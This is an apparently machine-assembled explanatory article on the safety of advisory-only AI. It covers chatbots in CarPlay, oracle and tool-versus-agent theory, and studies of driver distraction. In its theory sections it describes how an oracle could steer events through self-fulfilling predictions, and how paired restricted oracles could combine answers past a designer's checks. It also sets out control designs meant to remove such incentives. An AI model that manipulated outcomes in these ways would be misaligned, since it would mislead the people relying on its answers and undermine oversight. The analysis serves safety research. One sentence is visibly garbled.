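# Whether advisory-only AI systems are safe when humans act on their outputs

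## What an advisory-only AI is and how its output leads to action

An advisory-only AI system can speak, write or display information, but it lacks actuation, the power to change the world directly, for example by steering a car, dosing a drug or sending a payment. Software that recommends a dose to a nurse, who then sets the pump, is advisory-only. It would no longer be advisory-only if it were connected to the pump and could set the dose itself. An advisory-only system affects the world only through people, mainly its operator, the person who receives the output and performs the task. The operator may be a driver, a pilot, a doctor or someone asking a chatbot about a rash.

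Companies and researchers often prevent AI systems from acting directly as a safety measure, reasoning that a system that can only talk can do little damage. How much risk this removes depends on what people do with the system's advice and, when they are doing something dangerous, on how listening affects them.

### Chatbots in CarPlay

CarPlay is Apple's system for running iPhone apps on a car's built-in screen. Until 2026, Apple's Siri was the only assistant drivers could talk to through CarPlay. Version 26.4 of the iPhone software opened it to chatbots from other companies. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Brings CarPlay Support for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), these apps answer questions hands-free but cannot control the vehicle or the iPhone's functions. They also have no wake word, so the driver has to open the app before talking to it. ChatGPT arrived in April. Hall's *CarPlay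 now works with five major chatbot apps* lists ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Meta AI and Claude as available by September. Google's Gemini followed in November.

According to Apple's developer guide, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.4 adds a new category of CarPlay apps* (2026), voice must be the main way of using an AI app in CarPlay, and developers should not answer questions with text or pictures. AppleInsider's *AI agents are coming to CarPlay but they're not getting the keys* reports that Apple approves each app individually, limits it to three levels of screens and lets it hold the car's audio only while someone is using the voice feature. Calling these apps "voice-only" is a slight exaggeration, because iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a permitted list of nearby places with a small map.

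Apple's own pages confirm the general design. In Apple's developer talk *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026), an engineer describes a voice screen with a prompt, an animated icon and up to two action buttons. In *Entitlement review and monetization*, a reply to a developer, Apple asks for features that are meaningful to use while driving and never require the driver to handle the phone. But the talk contains no rule against controlling the car, and in it Apple tells developers that their apps can "perform actions". Its examples are buttons that start navigation or place a phone call.

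According to OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay*, ChatGPT cannot control the car or affect other apps there, and it has no access to maps, vehicle information or live location. ChatGPT in CarPlay is therefore advisory-only with respect to driving, but a system can lack actuation over one thing and have it over another. Dnistran reports in *Google’s Gemini AI Assistant Now Works On Apple CarPlay* that Gemini can read a driver's email and calendar if the driver permits it. Reading email is not actuation, but an assistant that could also send replies would have actuation over the inbox, even if it had none over the brakes.

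### Why people expect it to be safe

There is a serious argument that advisory-only systems are safe because people can reject their errors and still use their good advice. When a chatbot advises a driver, a wrong answer can cause a crash only if the driver hears it, accepts it and carries it out, and the driver can stop at any point. Drivers can see the road, which the chatbot cannot. They are licensed, answer to the law for a collision, and would be in the crash themselves. They are also slow compared with machines, which limits how fast errors spread. A fault in a connected system could affect thousands of cars at once, whereas each driver would have to accept a chatbot's bad advice separately. A programmer can write checks only for errors they have thought of, but a driver told to turn onto a railway line can refuse without any rule about railways.

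Much of this is right, and it explains why keeping the AI from acting directly is a sensible first step. But the argument depends on an operator who notices that there is something to decide, knows enough to tell good advice from bad, has time to think and is free to say no. Even when the operator has the knowledge and the time, their review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to miss what the machine did not report. The argument also covers only advice that somebody acts on, so it leaves out cases such as a driver who ignores the answer but misses a brake light while listening to it.

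Companies make this assumption in passing on their product pages. Microsoft tells users of its Copilot assistant that they can hold voice conversations "safely while you drive", but advises them on the same page to avoid interacting with the device while the vehicle is moving. OpenAI gives nearly identical advice. Both companies presumably mean that drivers should avoid touching the device but can talk to it, which would imply that the danger comes from handling the device and looking at it.

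*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also recommends keeping a human in the loop when language models are tried in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The review covered 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. It rated none of the applications as ready for industry to adopt now, three as near-term and 63 as fit only for research. Only four studies had reached at least the pilot stage. The recommended tasks for trials are tidying up sensor names, answering technicians' questions from manuals, helping to build energy models, and serving as an advisory interface around a conventional controller. The review leaves autonomous operation to further research. Researchers have not always kept within these limits. One reviewed system took in heat maps and occupants' feedback and issued temperature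 settings in a real office.

The reasons Neubauer and colleagues give for caution also make human review harder to rely on. They cite a model whose accuracy at diagnosing faults on a standard test of air handling units rose from 29.5% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), but which needed separate fine-tuning for chillers and other equipment. They also cite a system whose recommendations changed from one run to the next. A technician who has watched the first model succeed on air handlers for months has little reason to doubt it on a chiller. The technician also can't always check the advice. Neubauer and colleagues observe that most facility teams lack the expertise needed to resolve faults and optimise a plant. That shortage is a large part of why a building would want a language model, and it means the technician is often least able to judge the advice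 when it would be most useful.

### Routes from output to effect

The safety argument concerns one route from output to action, the content effect, which is the harm or benefit that results when the operator follows what the advice says. Most content effects are harmless or useful. TechRadar's *I tried using ChatGPT in CarPlay* describes a driver who was on his way to pick up coffee and asked for something interesting to do nearby with twenty spare minutes. After he explained where he was, ChatGPT suggested a riverside walk or a bookshop. If he had followed either suggestion, the chatbot would have influenced where the car went, even though it could not steer.

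Other questions carry more risk. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) catalogues 129 kinds of risk in driving assistants and provides one unsafe or non-compliant request for each. Its introduction gives the example that a driver might ask whether it is all right to overtake on the right if the left lane is blocked. Overtaking on the right is normal in Britain, but many countries that drive on the right restrict it. An assistant without live location may have to rely on the driver to mention the country.

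The same team put their requests to six language models. In the largest group, technical risks, the models refused between 19% of requests (DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral-Small) and 58% (Gemma2-9B). These models are small or older, and the team tested only one wording of each risk. Refusal is also a crude measure of safety, since a model can answer a dangerous request by advising the driver against it. Still, some widely used models often answered such requests, which leaves more of the filtering to the driver.

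An attention effect is harm or benefit that comes from attending to the system during another task, whether or not the advice is right. For example, the TechRadar writer, stuck behind slow vehicles, asked why traffic jams happen and got a sound explanation of how one person's slowing down spreads backwards along a line. The answer gave him nothing to carry out, so it had no content effect on his driving and could affect it only by occupying him. The conversation might delay his reaction to the car in front, or it might keep him awake on a dull motorway at night. Being able to refuse bad advice doesn't protect a driver from harmful distraction, because a correct answer takes just as long to listen to as a wrong one.

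Adaptation effects are changes in the operator's skill, vigilance or habits that build up over months of using the system. A driver who asks an assistant about every warning light may never learn which ones mean "stop now", and then won't know whether to stop when the phone has no signal. Habits can also form with very little effort. CarPlay by default reopens the last app when the phone reconnects, and OpenAI offers a setting that makes ChatGPT open directly in voice mode. With both in place, a driver who talked to the chatbot yesterday may start today's trip with it already listening. Finding out whether this makes people talk more while driving would require a test that lasts longer than a single drive.

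The last route begins before the operator hears anything. Developers adjust chatbots based on which answers users rate highly, how long they stay and whether they come back. If developers keep the versions that get a certain reaction from people, they select outputs for their influence, even if nobody set out to influence anyone. Suppose a company tunes a car assistant for longer conversations. Versions that end each answer with a question will do well, the company will keep them, and drivers will talk through more junctions than before. The CarPlay documents contain no evidence that any of these chatbots works this way. The possibility matters because this kind of selection would weaken the operator as a filter. A driver who rejects nine out of ten bad suggestions is a good defence against random mistakes, but a poor one against suggestions that were kept because similar drivers accepted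 them.

### How free the operator is

Systems connected in the same way can leave people very different amounts of choice. A reference book leaves the most. A driver who looks up tyre pressures in the handbook has asked the question, is probably parked, and can compare the answer with the sticker on the door. Nothing happens unless the driver then does all the work of acting on the answer.

A navigation instruction allows less freedom. The software controls when the driver hears "Turn left in 200 metres", gives no reason, and leaves a few seconds to respond. The driver may ignore the instruction and take a detour, but has to go somewhere at the junction. In an unfamiliar town, following the instruction is easiest, and the driver may have no reason to refuse.

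With one-click approval, the system prepares the action and the person only approves it with a tap. For example, Apple suggests that conversational apps offer buttons that start a route after the driver asks about a destination. In the same talk, Apple describes how a navigation app can share its route with supported cars, which may use it for automatic lane changes, if the driver approves when first pairing the phone. Apple does not present the two features as a sequence, but they could be combined. A chatbot could suggest a place, the driver could tap once to start the route, and the car could later change lanes automatically to follow it. The chatbot would not control the car directly at any stage, and the driver's part in choosing the destination would be one tap.

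The most binding outputs are instructions that the operator must obey. For example, a delivery firm's software might tell drivers which stop comes next, while managers dock the pay of anyone who departs from the order. The software isn't connected to the van, and the driver still steers and can brake in an emergency. But the firm and its software choose the route, and the driver does little more than carry it out.

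Every system on this scale is advisory-only because a person has to act on its output, but how much that person decides varies. The same product can also move along the scale. ChatGPT is close to a reference book when it suggests where to eat, but its advice is closer to an instruction when a driver asks, at night and with children in the back, whether a car with a flashing engine light can reach the next exit, because the driver has little time and no second source. The risk from the content of the advice depends on how often it is wrong, how often the operator follows it when it is wrong, and how bad the result would be. Circumstances can change all three, even though the system still acts only through a person.

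### Safe compared with what

Calling an advisory system safe implies a comparison, usually with something unnamed. One possible comparison is with the same system when it is able to act directly. A rough version of that comparison already exists for cars. Google lists car controls among the features drivers can use through Gemini or Google Assistant in vehicles with the assistant built in. Gemini began replacing the older assistant in these cars in April 2026, as Agnihotri (2026) announced in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*.

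Taking controls away from an assistant prevents it from making errors with them, but can also leave the driver with more to do. A CarPlay user cannot ask ChatGPT to lower the temperature or skip a song, and so may reach for the dial. The TechRadar writer grew a little annoyed at having to tap the screen before each conversation. Withholding control is surely worthwhile for steering, given how much damage a mistake could do, but it may well not be for cabin heating.

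The other possible comparison is with the no-advice baseline, which is how well the same operators perform the same task without the system. A chatbot can compare well with a version of itself that steers the car and still leave drivers worse off than having no chatbot, because comparing the two versions leaves out any distraction the conversation causes. Conversely, an assistant that gives some wrong answers may still help drivers who would otherwise have guessed.

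"Without the system" means different things for different drivers. Apple calls CarPlay the "safer way to use your iPhone in the car", which compares it with using the phone directly. That comparison is fair for drivers who would otherwise pick up the phone, and a voice chatbot may well reduce their risk. For a driver who would have driven in silence, any attention the conversation takes from the road adds risk.

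## Theory: how a system that only answers questions can influence events

Researchers were arguing about advisory-only AI well before chatbots were available in cars. They mostly had in mind a future system more intelligent than any person, and they called its advisory-only version an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom start from the premises that machine intelligence may well pass the human level, and that a system far beyond it could direct the future according to goals its designers had got wrong. Giving such a system the right goals had proved harder than expected, so they examined the more modest plan of letting it only answer questions, and found that even this is hard to make safe.

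People ask questions because they intend to use the answers, so an answer can change what it describes. This difficulty arises even if the system lacks superhuman intelligence.

### Tools, oracles and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the oracle was the wrong model to start from. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with risks from AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change a setting and look at another. The scores don't depend on whether the driver accepts a route, so nothing in the program's design rewards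 tricking anyone.

*Tools versus agents* compares two kinds of program that Karnofsky described. Both first calculate which action would most increase some measure, given the data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives to it. Karnofsky's argument depends on the calculation being separable from the execution, as it is in most software, and on the summary being a plain display of results. He also expected general AI to develop this way by default.

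The tool is safer only if the person reading the summary can recognise a bad plan. *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any reader would reject the first, but most bad plans are harder to spot. A summary has to leave out nearly all of a plan's consequences, and a program can omit the one that matters without any intent to deceive. For example, a route planner that reports only time and distance will not show that the fastest route passes a school as children are leaving.

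Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he renamed Karnofsky's tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The name implies that they are a kind of oracle and share the problems of oracles. According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, two of his main points are that tool AI is not trivial to build and that it is not obvious that general AI should or will develop that way.

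*oracle ai*, a page of the Alignment Forum's wiki, raises a more abstract objection. Very few of the beliefs a system could hold are correct, so something must select the correct ones, and that selection is already an optimisation process with a goal. This is true, but a process that selects beliefs for matching a fixed set of facts gains nothing by changing those facts. The system becomes dangerous when it can also score well by changing the facts to match its beliefs.

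In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen expects people to abandon tool AIs, even if they are safer, for economic and technical reasons. The economic reason is that human supervisors slow the system down. If a supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, faster software can at most double the system's speed. Supervisors can also become a source of error. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, people at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes were increasingly deciding the games.

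Agents have a technical advantage over tools because a system learns better when it can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to compute. An agent can also do a tool's work by only communicating, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent can learn when not to act. That is a large assumption for safety, because an agent that reliably knew when not to act would have little need to be limited to giving advice.

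Branwen and Karnofsky are partly answering different questions, since Branwen's argument that agents outcompete tools does not show that tools are dangerous. But the competitive pressures that favour agents also push advisory systems towards one-click approval, and Branwen observes that users check a tool's answers less as they trust it more.

Google Maps shows how much a tool can change without having a goal. Branwen points out that such apps have enough users to alter traffic, sometimes making it worse through an effect called Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 cars cross a town by two routes. Each route combines a wide road that always takes 45 minutes with a narrow one that takes a minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 65 minutes. Then an app shows everyone a short lane that joins the two narrow roads. The app is correct that using both narrow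 roads is now the fastest choice for each driver. When all 4,000 do it, each trip takes 80 minutes, and a driver who switched back to a wide road while the others stayed would need 85. The app's correct answers have therefore made every trip 15 minutes longer.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A single answer can also make itself accurate. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and only a high estimate will lead them to invest and everyone to work harder. In this example, announcing a chance of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes that the true chance, though the result at 0.8 is unstable.

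Write B for the startup's success, A for everything known about it, and p for the announced probability. The announcement is self-consistent if

P(B given A and answer p) = p.

In words, once people have heard p, the chance of success is p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, because the function from announced chance to resulting chance returns it unchanged. Economists and philosophers once debated whether public predictions about society could be correct at all, given that people react to them. Heitzig credits Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, with showing in 1954 that such predictions can be correct if the reaction has no sudden jumps. For a single probability, this follows from a graph of the resulting chance against the announced one, both from 0 to 1. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal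 somewhere, and the announcement is correct wherever it does.

The curve can meet the diagonal several times. Heitzig gives a formula for the founder's world in which this happens at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Near 0.1 the curve is shallow, so small errors shrink. If the oracle first announces 0.40, the true chance becomes about 0.31. If it then announces 0.31, the chance falls to about 0.23, and further corrections bring it to about 0.17, then 0.14, until it settles at 0.1. Near 0.8 the curve is steeper than the diagonal, so errors grow. Announcing 0.79 makes the true chance slightly lower than 0.79, and repeated corrections lead down to 0.1. An oracle that starts just above 0.8 and corrects itself ends at 0.9.

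The oracle therefore cannot choose which number to report from facts about the startup, because the product, the founder and the market are the same in all three cases and each number would be accurate. Reporting 0.1 nearly dooms the company and reporting 0.9 nearly assures its success, so whatever rule selects the number also determines what happens to the founder. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use its freedom to choose among true answers to bring about outcomes that suit it. He doesn't object to the influence itself, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers.

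### Ability and incentive

Whether a system would learn this depends on how its developers score it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, study the problem with diagrams in which each arrow means "affects". A simplified diagram for a question-answering system looks like this:

```
question → answer → what people do → event → score
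             │                                 ↑
             └─────────────────────────────────┘
```

The lower arrow is there because the score compares the answer with the event. The system can influence the event because arrows lead from the answer to the event. It has an incentive to do so only if arrows also lead from the event to the score. Formally, a system has an incentive to influence something when controlling it would allow a strictly higher expected score. Everitt and colleagues prove that, once any information that is useless for the decision has been removed from the diagram, such an incentive requires a path of arrows from the thing to the score. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the diagram does not specify how strong each arrow is.

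An ordinary oracle can influence the events it predicts and be rewarded for the result. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system receives a perfect score for accuracy.

It might seem that a strict enough penalty for inaccuracy would keep the answers honest. Suppose developers charge the oracle the square of its error: (1 − p)² if the startup succeeds and p² if it fails. When the answer has no effect on the outcome, reporting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The guarantee fails when the answer moves the outcome. Applying the squared penalty to Heitzig's curve gives these results:

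| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Forecasts of 0 and 1 score best, although both are false. Announcing certain failure brings the company close enough to failure that the forecast is rarely wrong. Announcing certain success works equally well, so the scoring does not favor the outcome the founder wants. Branwen recounts Bostrom's earlier, more general worry that an oracle can make its task easier by making the world simpler to predict. The table shows that a reward for accuracy is enough to create this incentive if the system can anticipate its own effect and its developers score it on events that its answers have influenced.

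### The counterfactual oracle

One remedy is to score only the answers that nobody has read. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call a system scored this way a counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assume that the system is extremely capable and that some possible answer would serve its ends at the users' expense.

The oracle first commits to an answer, and then a random draw decides what happens to it. Usually the episode ends at once with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs. The answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the real outcome, and the oracle receives a score for accuracy. Let E stand for erasure, let I be 1 when E occurs and 0 otherwise, and let S be a proper scoring rule for the answer o and the outcome F. The reward is

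R = I × S(F, o).

Only erased answers count toward the score, so the best answer is the expected value of F given E, which is the outcome to expect if nobody sees the answer. When people do read the answer, the score is always zero, so no arrow in the diagram leads to the score. When the score is real, nobody has read the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to what people do. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the system never has both the ability and the incentive to influence events at the same time.

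Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed baseline of between 0 and 25. When people did see it, the profit became 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from episodes in which nobody saw the prediction. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error in the episodes that people read never went away. For a company with a baseline of 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 when people read that prediction. The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

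Heitzig objects that anyone who has read a counterfactual answer is no longer in the situation it describes. In his startup example, a counterfactual oracle would report the chance of success without an announcement, which is 0.4. Once the investors read that report, the true chance would drop to 0.31.

Heitzig's objection is decisive for forecasts of how people will react to the forecast, but weak for warnings. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that when people ask about future risks, they want self-defeating predictions. An engineer who asks which bridge will fail next winter wants to know what would happen if nobody intervened, so that the failure can be prevented. A counterfactual answer gives her that. It is much less useful to an investor deciding how much to put into the startup, because the share price will reflect the published forecast.

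The design has practical limits. It can learn only from questions whose outcomes a machine can check without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a medical treatment, where the oracle's opinion is informative only if someone actually tries the treatment after an erasure. The design also requires that users not put the question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A laboratory can easily set this condition, but it is hard to meet when a driver has five chatbots on the same screen.

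Holtman's variant does not require erasing any real answers. The system plans as if its users will see a blank screen, although they actually see the answer. It must therefore predict a situation that never occurs in its data. Holtman suggests using records of what happened when people asked about something else, since an answer about the weather is as uninformative about a startup as a blank screen.

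### The low-bandwidth oracle

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, people can read every answer, but the oracle must pick from a list of answers that its designers believe are each harmless. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". Suppose the list contains ten companies and the question is which share will rise most this week. The oracle names one, and people trade as they please. At the end of the week, the oracle scores 1 if that company ranks first, 0 if it ranks last, and evenly spaced values for the ranks in between.

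The score must concern only the present question. If the oracle could gain later from an answer given now, it might produce a series of answers that are each harmless alone but harmful together. The same problem arises when several restricted oracles answer the same question. Two oracles limited to five bits each can together pick out one of 1,024 answers, so a designer who checks only the 32 messages available to each will miss the combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a second oracle only after the first has received its score.

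The restriction works against long, persuasive or technically dangerous messages but not, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge, against self-fulfilling predictions. If traders trust the oracle, naming a company may make its share price rise. They recommend asking only questions where publishing the answer leaves the best answer unchanged, and they say the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. A question can pass this test even if the answer has some effect. For example, if one company's share price was already going to rise the most by a wide margin, the extra buying changes the size of its lead but not which company comes first.

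Someone has to know in advance how people will react to an answer, which is difficult. Even a short answer can be dangerous, since "yes" in reply to "Will this bank fail by Friday?" could start a run on the bank. Limiting the length of answers reduces how much a system can convey and can be useful in practice, but it doesn't limit the consequences of a single word.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

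Much of machine learning already removes the incentive in a simpler way. In supervised learning, developers train a system on examples whose correct answers they fixed beforehand. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the system's outputs cannot change those answers during training, and that after deployment it still behaves as if its outputs had no effect, whether or not they do. The system can still influence events, but it has never been rewarded for doing so. This no longer holds if developers keep training the system on outcomes that its own answers helped to cause, as they do when they tune a chatbot on its users' reactions.

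Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the most developed proposal of this kind in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Scientist AI is a design and a set of requirements, and they have not yet built a system that meets them all. The design's core, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability.

The first step is to prepare the data. Most text is recorded as a claim by a particular source on a particular date, so a page claiming that the Earth is flat is recorded only as evidence that the source said so. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded as facts. This is meant to make the Predictor treat people's goals and falsehoods as things to explain, whereas a model trained to continue human text might imitate them.

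Training then pushes the Predictor towards the posterior, which is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from a broad set of starting assumptions and this fixed body of data. The central rule is that no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The rule also covers less obvious cases, such as keeping whichever saved version of the model made the best forecasts after release. Developers may add later events to a new dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

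The Predictor may still predict the effects of predictions. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an action from outside, so one can ask how likely the startup is to succeed if the oracle announces 0.9, 0.4, or nothing. Each question has a single answer, and together the answers give the founder's curve. The problem of several solutions returns only when a number has to be chosen for release. Separate code, called the scaffold, makes that choice and must follow written criteria that can be audited. One permitted criterion is to prefer the self-consistent answer with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

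This lets people inspect the decision about the founder's future, though somebody still has to make it. If the auditors count a failed startup as a harm, the scaffold will report 0.9 and investors will fund the startup, which may be better for the founder than for her competitors.

The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of the specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, it withholds the answer. Because this check relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm could defeat it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm by more than an accepted amount compared with never answering. They measure this increase using the posterior's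 probabilities.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Here νₜ(dangerous) is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after t steps of training. The other terms depend on grouping all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have roughly the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If at most one Predictor in a million were dangerous in every band before training, and training could multiply that share by at most a hundred, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten thousand. The proof adds up the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor from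 each band.

The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches kinds of Predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. Its result is reassuring only if C_bad and R_shell are also small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because training contains no signal pointing towards harmful effects, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm would take many errors in the same direction. They also assume that the starting assumptions and the data are neutral, and that a Predictor matching the posterior perfectly would be safe behind the guardrail. They acknowledge that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

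Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm a hundred users, the guardrail might have to misjudge safety a hundred times for each one. If each error were independent and had a one in a hundred chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. The theorem does not rely on independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. But it may be misleading, because a network that misses a warning sign in one conversation will probably miss it in the next, since the same parameters produce both judgements. One misconception could cause thousands of errors, and this is much more likely than that many errors happening independently.

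The guarantee also covers only harm that comes from the Predictor's own hidden tendencies. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, misuse by people, the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, attacks through deliberately crafted questions, and interactions between Predictors. For an advisory system in everyday use, these exclusions cover a large part of the risk. For example, a chatbot that gives a driver the wrong rule for overtaking has most likely made an honest mistake. The guardrail also relies on silence being safe, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. Silence could be risky, for example, when a driver asks whether a flashing engine light means "stop now".

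### An answer in the form of a set

Heitzig's own proposal is to leave the oracle no choice by having it report a set of probabilities instead of one. Requiring only that the set include the chance of success after people hear it is too weak. The set from 0 to 1 always qualifies but gives the founder no information. The sets containing only 0.1 and only 0.9 also qualify, so the oracle could still choose between those two predictions.

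Heitzig therefore asks for more. A person who hears a set may narrow it down, for instance by acting on its most hopeful value. Write f(C′) for the chance that results when people act on a smaller set C′ taken from the reported set C. He calls C strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ is contained in C }.

Every way of rethe oracle's answer must lead to a probability in the reported set, and every probability in the set must result from some reading. Several sets may meet this condition, but by the Knaster-Tarski theorem one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle reports that one. One procedure for finding it starts with the empty set, which stands for refusing to answer, and adds the probability the event would have after a refusal. It then repeatedly adds the probabilities that would result from every answer that can be made from the values collected so far. In some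 cases the set is complete only after its limiting values are added. If the answer doesn't influence events, the set contains only the ordinary single probability.

In the startup example, Heitzig assumes that an ambiguous answer unsettles the founder and pulls the chance of success towards 0.4, its value if the oracle says nothing. The smallest set then contains everything from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.4. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because a process that starts at 0.4 drifts downwards and never reaches them. If people reacted to a range no more extremely than to the single values in it, and Heitzig allowed only unbroken intervals, the answer would be the range from 0.1 to 0.4. He also offers an even-handed version that must include every self-consistent single value, which for the startup runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

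Both versions follow a rule fixed in advance, so the system has no discretion, but the founder's prospects still depend on which version the designers adopt. By Heitzig's formula, the even-handed set leaves her with a chance of about 0.41. The smallest set, which has a gloomier range, leaves her with about 0.22, roughly half her chance if the oracle had refused to answer. Heitzig calls the choice between the versions a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better. His construction keeps a system from steering events through its choice among true answers, as he intended, but he did not design it to make the answer good for the person who asked.

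Heitzig suggests that the scaffold in Bengio and colleagues' design could use his rule in place of a preference for less harm. His rule does not quite fit the design, because the scaffold releases one number and the rule produces a set. The change would also alter the aim. A preference for less harmful answers deliberately steers events in a direction that people have approved, while Heitzig's rule avoids steering them, whatever the outcome.

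### The part that theory takes as given

All of these results concern incentives. Researchers can use the way developers score a system to work out whether it would gain by influencing events, and can sometimes prove that it would not. In their models, they assume how people respond. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the 70% and 60% in their experiment, and Heitzig constructed his curve to meet the diagonal in three places.

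There can be several true answers to choose from only if that curve is somewhere at least as steep as the diagonal, meaning that over some range, raising the announced chance by one percentage point raises the real chance by at least a point. Investors in a fashionable startup may react that strongly, whereas a driver who hears that there is a 30% chance of rain does not affect the rain. For most advice the slope is unknown, and it probably differs between a relaxed user and a hurried one. Heitzig lists estimating it among his open problems, because we can observe an outcome only for the answer actually given. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions affect results, and adding the outcomes to the training data.

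The models also leave out attention effects, because the readers in them have no other task to be distracted from. Measuring how people respond to advice, or how much it distracts them, requires experiments in which similar people do the same task but receive different answers or no answer.

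## Experiments on drivers: the mental workload of talking to a car

Driving is a good test of the attention effect because it demands steady attention, researchers can measure it closely, and many people already talk to a machine while doing it. An experimenter can have the same person drive the same route twice, once in silence and once while tuning the radio by voice. The voice system cannot steer or brake, and it gives no advice about driving. If the driver reacts more slowly or checks fewer side streets while using it, the likely cause is that talking to it took attention away from driving.

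A task can take a driver's eyes off the road, hands off the wheel or mind off the driving. Voice systems are meant to solve the first two problems, but they still impose cognitive workload, the demand a task makes on a person's limited mental capacity. This workload is hard to see from outside. *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2013) notes that drivers wander more in their lane when they look away from the road, but less than usual when they are only thinking about something else. Two reviews of earlier experiments found that mental distraction had no reliable effect on steering or speed but did slow reactions. A passenger could easily see a distracted driver steering steadily and not notice the distraction.

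### The instruments

In the detection response task (DRT), the driver wears a small light on a headband, near the edge of vision, and a switch on one thumb. The light comes on every three to five seconds, and the driver presses the switch on seeing it. Some versions use a vibration instead. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, followed a draft of the international standard for the test, ISO 17488. Under that draft, a press within a tenth of a second does not count, and a press after 2.5 seconds counts as a miss. Slow or missed responses suggest that something else is using the driver's attention.

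The DRT is sensitive and works the same way in a laboratory and on a road. But its light appears in the same place every few seconds, which makes it much easier to notice than a cyclist coming out from behind a van. A driver might also press slowly because they are putting the road first. The test is itself an extra task that could add to the workload, but when Strayer and colleagues ran 19 people through their simulator without it, those people rated the workload no differently.

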